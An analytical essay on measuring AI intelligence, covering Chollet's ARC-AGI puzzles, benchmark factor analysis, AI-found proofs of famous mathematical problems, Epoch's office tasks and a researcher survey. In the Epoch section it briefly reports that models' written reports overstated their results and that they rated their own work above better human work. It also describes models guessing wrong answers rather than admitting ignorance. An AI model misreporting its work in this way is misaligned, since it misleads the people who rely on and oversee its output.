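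Suppose two systems play a card game. The newcomer starts with 0.2 of the necessary information, gets another 0.3 from practice, works out the remaining 0.5 for itself, and reaches a skill of 0.9. Its score is its skill times the share it had to work out, divided by the share it already had or got from practice, which is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The expert starts with 0.95, needs no practice and plays perfectly, but had only 0.05 left to work out, so its score is 1 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. The expert plays better, but the newcomer's score is about 17 times the expert's. The expert's stored skill lowers its score in two ways, by making the task easier and by adding to the information it had to work with.

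Chollet's example is a program that stores a good move for each of an enormous number of game situations and, in a new situation, plays the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, this associative memory could master any video game, but it would generalise only to situations close to those it had stored. He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way.

The formula counts only knowledge relevant to a task as prior knowledge, so a language model trained on much of the web scores low on tasks its training prepared it for, but could score high on others. To apply the formula, researchers would have to find out how much of each solution the training text contained, which is very hard.

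Chollet's definition gives little credit to a doctor who recognises a rare disease at once after thirty years of practice, though people would ordinarily count that as intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. His formula also includes a subjective value for each task, and he proposed valuing the tasks that matter to people, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

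### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a set of coloured-grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, on which researchers based ConceptARC. He wanted the puzzles to depend only on knowledge that people have from infancy, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge. Each puzzle provides only a few examples, which also limits the solver's experience. However, the score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so a high score is evidence of efficient learning only if the solver did not prepare for this kind of puzzle.

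The ARC Prize foundation runs contests on the puzzles and introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. In March 2026 it added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with contest results and later reports.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
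| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system for refining answers | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
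| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its maker's memory features |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its maker's memory features |

Contest entries run offline on limited hardware and face hidden puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer separate the leaders.

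ARC Prize (2024) began its contests to find out whether artificial general intelligence needs new ideas. During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. Entrants on a separate leaderboard could use the largest language models and a thousand times the computing budget, but they scored about the same, which suggested that size alone was not enough. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power, and ARC Prize took this as evidence that a model could adapt to puzzles it had not seen. The jump in 2025 came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle.

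According to IntuitionLabs, people solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This means that at least two testers solved each puzzle. The average individual solved about 60%, and the best models have scored far higher than that.

### Whose memory counts

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same games played under two setups. ARC Prize's standard setup keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down between moves, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the standard setup understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

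TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with memory features and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different setups. The comparable increase, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in under two months, is still very large.

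ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to give every company's model the same conditions, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. But a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting a model do the same seems fair if the purpose is to compare models with people. The lower score from the standard setup is more informative if the purpose is to find out what a frozen network can do with only its own notes. The setup also changes which model ranks first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with memory features.

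### Faster learning than people, at a higher price

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than its predecessors, because its score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and for each level took the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with memory features, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

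It observed instead that leading models show something close to a yes-or-no pattern. Once a model has worked out how a game functions, it plays about as efficiently as people do. This pattern applies to each game separately, so it is compatible with the degree view. The scores between May and September show that the number of games a model can work out has been a matter of degree.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per attempted game that ARC Prize paid its testers before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and presents this as support for Chollet's approach. However, Chollet's formula concerns how much information a learner needs, and he listed computing, time and energy as separate kinds of efficiency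 that someone might want to measure. A system can therefore learn from less experience than a person and still use far more electricity.

ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent things, according to Faisal. When the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, which counts against a possible complaint that it changes its standard with each new test.

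A more serious worry is that the tests measure a talent for ARC puzzles rather than general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raised this objection to Chollet's definition, and a result in Faisal's report supports it. A model with 76 million parameters, over ten thousand times smaller than one with 10^12, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the best contest entry's score on the hidden puzzles a year earlier. It is hard to believe that such a small model is generally intelligent.

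Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, using an open model that he compressed to fit on limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent revises their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, agents try short sequences of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

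Chollet would say that some of the intelligence behind this score is Frieder's. But Frieder did not train on the test games, so the agents had to discover each game's rules during play. His engineering explains why the agents search well, but it doesn't include the answers. A further check would be whether a solver can reuse a rule it has found. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes this for ARC-AGI-1, testing whether the rule behind a correct grid also works on closely related cases. This would catch solvers like the models that filled in ConceptARC grids correctly but stated the wrong rule.

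### Do the scores rise and fall together?

A single scale would be more plausible if models that did well on one kind of test also did well on the others. People who score above average on vocabulary tend to score above average on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes too. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor, usually called g, the single number per person that best accounts for the correlations.

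Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated and shared a strong common factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as size increased. Ilić and Gignac thought the models might share an underlying efficiency in processing information, as people may, but left open whether the tests measured intelligence or mostly knowledge the models had acquired.

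Model size and training data can produce a general factor in test scores without any common ability. For comparison, a city library has the books to answer more questions about both history and chemistry than a village library, because it has more books of every kind. Across a thousand libraries, scores on the two subjects would correlate strongly, even though history books don't help answer chemistry questions. Developers tend to train language models on similar mixtures of web text, so a larger model trained on more of it gets better at history, chemistry and programming all at once. People, by contrast, have limited time, so studying chemistry leaves them less time for history.

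Many open models are also adaptations of a few base models. If one base model is good at everything and another is poor at everything, fifty adaptations of each will show a strong correlation between test scores based on only two independent cases.

Psychologists had a similar argument about people a century ago. Charles Spearman took the correlations between tests as evidence of a general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations could arise from many small, independent skills. Suppose there are 100 equally important skills, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With 12 tests, probably no skill would be used in all of them, but factor analysis would still find a common factor.

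Chollet makes a related point with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and jump well too, so a series of athletic tests would produce a common factor. That factor would not predict how people would do on the surface of Venus. A factor in models' scores likewise depends on which tests are in the sample, and people designed most of those tests around tasks that people can do.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the training of otherwise identical models. A correlation across finished models can't separate them. If extra training in mathematics alone also improved a model's legal reasoning, the two skills would share something beyond the amount of text. If every gain stayed within its own subject, the libraries would be the better comparison.

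### Building one score anyway

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which underlies many modern IQ tests, instead of looking for a factor in the models. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

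Both models are now old, but their scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. No healthy adult has that combination, and the total of 57% hides it. The total also depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. Chollet argued in 2019 that AI researchers should not use psychologists' list of human abilities as a template, because psychologists still dispute it and because it may be too closely modelled on people. The list does give "limited" a precise meaning, though, by identifying which abilities are missing. A product that keeps notes on its users might get some of the missing marks for memory, which again raises the question of what counts as part of the system.

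The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many published benchmarks. Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the difficulty. It finds the values that best fit the known scores, so models can be compared even if they have not all been run on the same tests. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Days later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models were 17 points apart when Epoch graded them on tasks from its own work.

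The method assumes a single capability, so it assigns each model one number whatever the data look like. The evidence for a single scale is therefore how well that number predicts scores on tests outside the index. The index also has no fixed zero. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged, so it can't show whether models have any intelligence, and a score of 174 doesn't mean twice as much capability as a score of 87. Legg and Hutter's measure has a zero, but almost nothing scores zero on it.

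### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that we stop trying to measure models' intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind current tests: that we want systems that do many things, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They defend only the first. Part of their evidence is that the models that scored best on ARC were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. This mismatch shows that the two tests measure different things, but not that ARC fails to measure ability, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

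They illustrate the proposal with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports. Another assumes handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and cannot find one that works. But the example assumes the sports have too little in common for such a property to exist, which is the point in dispute. Chollet's comparison with fitness suggests that in people they do share something.

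Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They also prove that testing on n tasks instead of one gives a guarantee about new tasks from the same distribution that is about √n times tighter, or about ten times tighter for 100 tasks. But the definition has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, with the distribution of tasks in place of the simplicity weights. Someone must choose the distribution, and a different choice can reverse the ranking, as it did for the chess program and the table learner.

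They also propose measuring how a model's success changes with task difficulty, to capture more than an average. The measure is 1/S, where S is the spread of the model's successes across levels of difficulty. They intend a small spread to indicate predictable performance that declines cleanly as tasks get harder. But suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 0.11, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. The number is useful only alongside a measure of how difficult the solved tasks are.

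The proposal still has a practical advantage. A hospital can choose a mix of tasks that resembles its own work, test several models on a sample of those tasks, and expect the results to predict how the models will do there. It does not need to decide whether the models are intelligent or whether their abilities have a common source.

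## How models perform in mathematics, research and other real work

Test suites consist of tasks that somebody already knows how to do. Between September and December 2026, AI systems answered three mathematical questions that nobody had answered before, so no model could have memorised a full solution. In the same months, Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own office, and none did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

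### Three famous problems

All three results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. This is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks right. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant.

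The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, which they treat as continuous rather than made of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the history:

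1. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. They asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction.
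3. The staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about as much text as a million books of 100,000 words. OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

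The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating that count gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any number x above about 2,700 is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. By his account, the search began in an easier setting, and he steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and announced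 the next day that every step was valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). But no readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

The invariant subspace problem asks whether a transformation must always keep some part of a space within itself. In a finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers keeps at least one line in place, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) ("Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?"). The open question concerned infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where a point can be an endless list of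 numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. For example, one transformation moves every number in the list one place to the right and puts 0 at the front. A list that began with 0 still begins with 0, so the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace.

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation whose only invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones, the whole space and the list of zeros. An internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it. Outsiders then rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three separate checkers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed all three and that its formal statement matches the original problem.

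### How much of the Navier–Stokes proof was new

The agents' proof builds on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years. Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, who works with them, explains it for a simpler set of fluid equations and lists OpenAI among those who have used it. In outline:

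1. Describe the flow as a sum of infinitely many layers, each much smaller and faster-changing than the one before.
2. Arrange the layers so that each one deforms the next, which makes the fluid there rotate faster.
3. Ignore effects that are too small to matter. Within a tiny layer, the larger layer around it hardly varies, so a very hard equation for the whole fluid turns into a list of much easier ones for single layers.
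4. Apply an outside force to the fluid that makes up for the errors left by these simplifications.
5. Choose the timing so that all the layers finish growing by a fixed moment. If the first took half a second and each later layer took half as long as the one before, infinitely many layers would finish within one second.

According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining obstacle was step 4, making the combined force smooth. The force on each layer was smooth, but the forces added together could be rough, and the prize problem allows only a smooth force. OpenAI's agents appear to have solved this for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had done it for the Euler equations using several companies' models.

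The agents took a difficult last step in a strategy that people had invented. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But the step was not routine, since experts had known exactly what was missing and had not supplied it. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from those of Alpöge and Buckmaster.

The outside force also makes the result less important to some mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and it is unclear whether the method works without one. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams.

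We can say less about the other two proofs. Alpöge's account suggests that the Riemann proof combines two ideas, but a reader can't easily tell from 17 million lines of code which steps are surprising. For the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians already had counterexamples in some Banach spaces, where points have lengths but there may be no angles between them. Claude found one in a Hilbert space, which is a Banach space with angles, and this extra structure puts more constraints on a counterexample.

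### Seven hundred smaller problems

Three successes are a small and carefully chosen sample. A larger one comes from the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked "Open" on the site to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes.

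| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its automatic checker as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Answers that were correct as mathematics | 63 |
| Answers that were correct and addressed the intended question | 13 |
| Answers that seem to be new | 4 |

Fifty proofs were correct but solved a different problem from the one Erdős intended, often a trivial one. Some problem statements contained copying errors, and others used a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. In one case Aletheia solved a fairly hard problem as Erdős had printed it, and outside experts then explained that the printed version contained a mistake. Lean would not have caught any of these mismatches, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement.

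Most of the new solutions were also modest. One followed immediately from published results, and two solved only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the four deserved a research paper of its own, and some were student exercises. The best solved problem 1051 with a classical idea, apparently without following any earlier human argument. One of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to that problem marked it wrong because it called an important step "standard" without proving it.

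The number of new solutions also shrank as people searched the literature, from as many as nine to five in an earlier version of the study and four in the current one. A survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), still gives five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, which both Aletheia and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved, was a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

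The Erdős study's figure of four in 700 is a poor guide to what models can do now. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems from Astra, a model it had not yet released, with Lean proofs for all ten. But faster models don't remove the slowest part of the Erdős study, which was finding out whether anyone had already solved the problem.

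### Tasks from an ordinary office

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or why. Most jobs have no such check, so Epoch AI built a test from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's test includes graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch judges the results as it would judge a person's.

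In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading scheme. In November Epoch tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have, but no model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

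Epoch is a single organisation, and its staff chose both the tasks and the standard, but the kind of failure is still informative. Someone who can't tell which of their findings matter will produce weak research however well they carry out each step, and a checker like Lean would not help them.

Epoch also tested whether models could invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to improve the training of an AI system. People had recently found a good method for this, which neither model had seen. Each model could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' written reports overstated their results.

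Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but neither fully solved the task. Some of their lead may have come from being newer. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about any impressive result from a model whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, because already knowing a good idea can look like the ability to think of it.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

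The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer, instead of saying they don't know, on factual questions they can't answer correctly. It calls this share the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

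These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show how often its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 20. It gives about 12 wrong answers, which is about 13% of its answers. Another model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the other 60. It gives about 7 wrong answers, which is about 14% of its answers. The second model's answers are slightly less reliable, even though it guesses far less often when it doesn't know.

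The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that learning to predict text doesn't inevitably make a model guess. Developers can apparently train a model to hold back, though it may then give fewer correct answers. Guessing is therefore weak evidence that language models as a class lack an ability, but it is a good reason to be careful with a particular product. We wouldn't call a person unintelligent just because they bluff more than half the time when they don't know the answer, though they would be a poor adviser.

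### How long a task models can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled people an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year.

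A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that would take a person about that long, not to how long the model works. The model fails half of such tasks, and they are largely software problems with answers that METR can check, so an employer can't assume it will handle every job of that length. Longer tasks also aren't always harder. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person many hours but little thought, while a proof that few people could find may take an afternoon.

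Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons use a real unit, since two hours is twice as long as one. For one kind of work, they support the view that intelligence comes in degrees. They don't put a proof, a software repair and a well-chosen research question on the same scale, and doing so would again require choosing how much each counts.

METR's result and Epoch's office test conflict less than they seem to. In checkable software tasks, as in Lean proofs, a model can often test its attempt and try again. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that AI has succeeded in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting because these fields have plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right answers. He expects it to do worse where feedback takes years, as in cancer research. But METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score,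 so progress on such tasks may be slower rather than permanently limited.

### Cleverness or intelligence

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, has proposed a term that allows for all these successes without calling them intelligence. "Artificial general cleverness" is the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by partly improvised means, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. The solutions may come from chance, computing power or the training data, and strict tests then filter out the wrong ones. In September, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that models can solve major open problems in many fields, but object to companies using such problems as benchmarks.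 This is consistent with Tao's term, which concerns how a system finds its answers, not how good they are.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits Tao's description well. A human strategy guided thousands of agents, which produced a vast amount of text, and Lean confirmed the parts that survived. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". A sceptic can welcome the comparison, since few people thought beating the world chess champion made Deep Blue intelligent.

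However, brute force can't be the whole explanation. The agents wrote about 10^11 tokens, far too few to try every possible version of even one paragraph, so they must have been searching among ideas that were already promising. Human mathematicians also borrow methods, try many ideas and discard most of them. To keep "cleverness" separate from intelligence, Tao would need to identify something in human thinking beyond skilful search through adapted ideas. Grounding in the physical world might qualify, but it is hard to see what role it plays in a proof about infinite-dimensional space.

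Supporters reply that we credit people with intelligence on much weaker evidence. We call a student intelligent for solving problems that thousands of others have solved, even if the student learned the method from a textbook. We would celebrate a mathematician who completed a colleague's programme and settled a famous question. Chen and colleagues made revolutionary discoveries their highest level of evidence, and the three proofs come much closer to that level than anything the group could cite in February 2026.

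This comparison is fair as far as the achievements go, but the same achievement supports different predictions about a person and a model. If a person proved a famous conjecture, we could be confident that they could also plan a modest research project and identify its main finding. Epoch's results don't justify the same confidence about models. Part of the contrast may arise because Epoch tested public models, while OpenAI says its internal model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Ethan Mollick, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, or a "jagged" one. This description is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, and it fits both the proofs and the office failures.

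### Missing failures and unknown training data

The published record of discoveries leaves out most failures. If a laboratory tried a thousand problems and solved ten, its list of solved problems would look the same as if it had tried only those ten. OpenAI disclosed more than usual about its Navier–Stokes work. It said that its agents began on every open Millennium Prize problem and that all the attempts together used about 300 billion tokens, so more than half went to something other than the proof it announced. But it also moved agents off the other problems early, so the lack of solutions to those problems isn't a fair test of what the agents could have done.

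Feng and colleagues make a related complaint about the claim that AI is accelerating science. People who make this claim usually cite cases where a model was faster than a person, and leave out the hours that experts spent on wrong answers, subtle errors and searches for earlier solutions. In Feng and colleagues' study, people had to examine 212 answers to find 13 good ones.

Unreported failures matter a great deal in judging how reliable a model is, but much less in judging whether it has an ability at all. Nobody could solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis by luck, so a single success on such a problem would be good evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have read, even if a thousand attempts at other problems failed.

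It is harder to establish where the ideas came from. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the solutions that people later found in the literature. They could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

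A company could test whether a model can come up with an idea rather than remember it by training the model only on text written before some discovery and asking it for the result. Epoch's experiment with the training method was a small version of this test, but it covered only one method and two models. Repeating the test across many discoveries would be expensive because each cut-off date needs a newly trained model, but it would provide far better evidence than another famous proof could.

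## Surveys and interviews on what researchers mean by intelligence

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether language models were intelligent. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, before any model had solved a famous open problem. About 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 71% disagreed.

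Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, research groups they knew, and mailing lists for fields from neuroscience to natural language processing, which studies software that handles human language. Of the respondents, 240 worked or studied in academia, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America. With a random sample of this size, the 29% figure would probably be within about five percentage points of the true one. But the respondents volunteered, so the true figure could be further away in either direction.

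### Thirteen possible criteria

Højer and colleagues picked out recurring ideas from the roughly seventy definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter had collected, and used them as criteria. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", then ticked those on the same list that systems such as ChatGPT lacked. Most criteria came with a short definition, but respondents used their own definitions of language understanding, creativity and consciousness.

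| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
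| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Respondents chose much the same criteria whatever their field, job or career stage, and Højer and colleagues conclude that researchers largely agree on the top three. But two of the three, generalisation and adaptability, are nearly the same. Højer and colleagues defined generalisation as handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. People who ticked one tended to tick the other, with a correlation of 0.45, the highest for any pair. Most respondents may therefore have had two main criteria rather than three, coping with novelty and reasoning.

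People can also agree on a criterion and disagree about whether a system meets it. Everyone in the dispute over GPT-4 and the shuffled alphabets cared about generalisation, but they disagreed about whether a model that needed a code tool had shown any. In the survey, 62% of respondents said that no existing test adequately measures intelligence. Tests of generalisation were the most popular option, chosen by 37%.

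The last column of the table probably understates what respondents thought the models lacked. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% did not tick embodiment as missing. Some may have ticked only the gaps that mattered to them, and others may have been unsure, so an unticked box is poor evidence that someone thought the models had the ability.

### Between ants and amoebas

Respondents also ticked which items on a list of living things and machines they considered intelligent. Almost everyone ticked the average human adult. Cats and ants also got more ticks than any machine. Chatbots built on language models got more ticks than amoebas, chess programs, self-driving cars and older chatbots. Agents built on language models got slightly fewer ticks than chatbots built on them, even though an agent can do more.

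The ranking is based on how many researchers consider something intelligent, not on how intelligent they consider it, so it does not show that researchers think ChatGPT is less intelligent than an ant. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers tick ants and 30 tick chatbots. Those 30 might all think chatbots are far more intelligent than ants, and the other 70 might think chatbots have no intelligence at all. The ranking would be the same if everyone thought chatbots were slightly less intelligent than ants.

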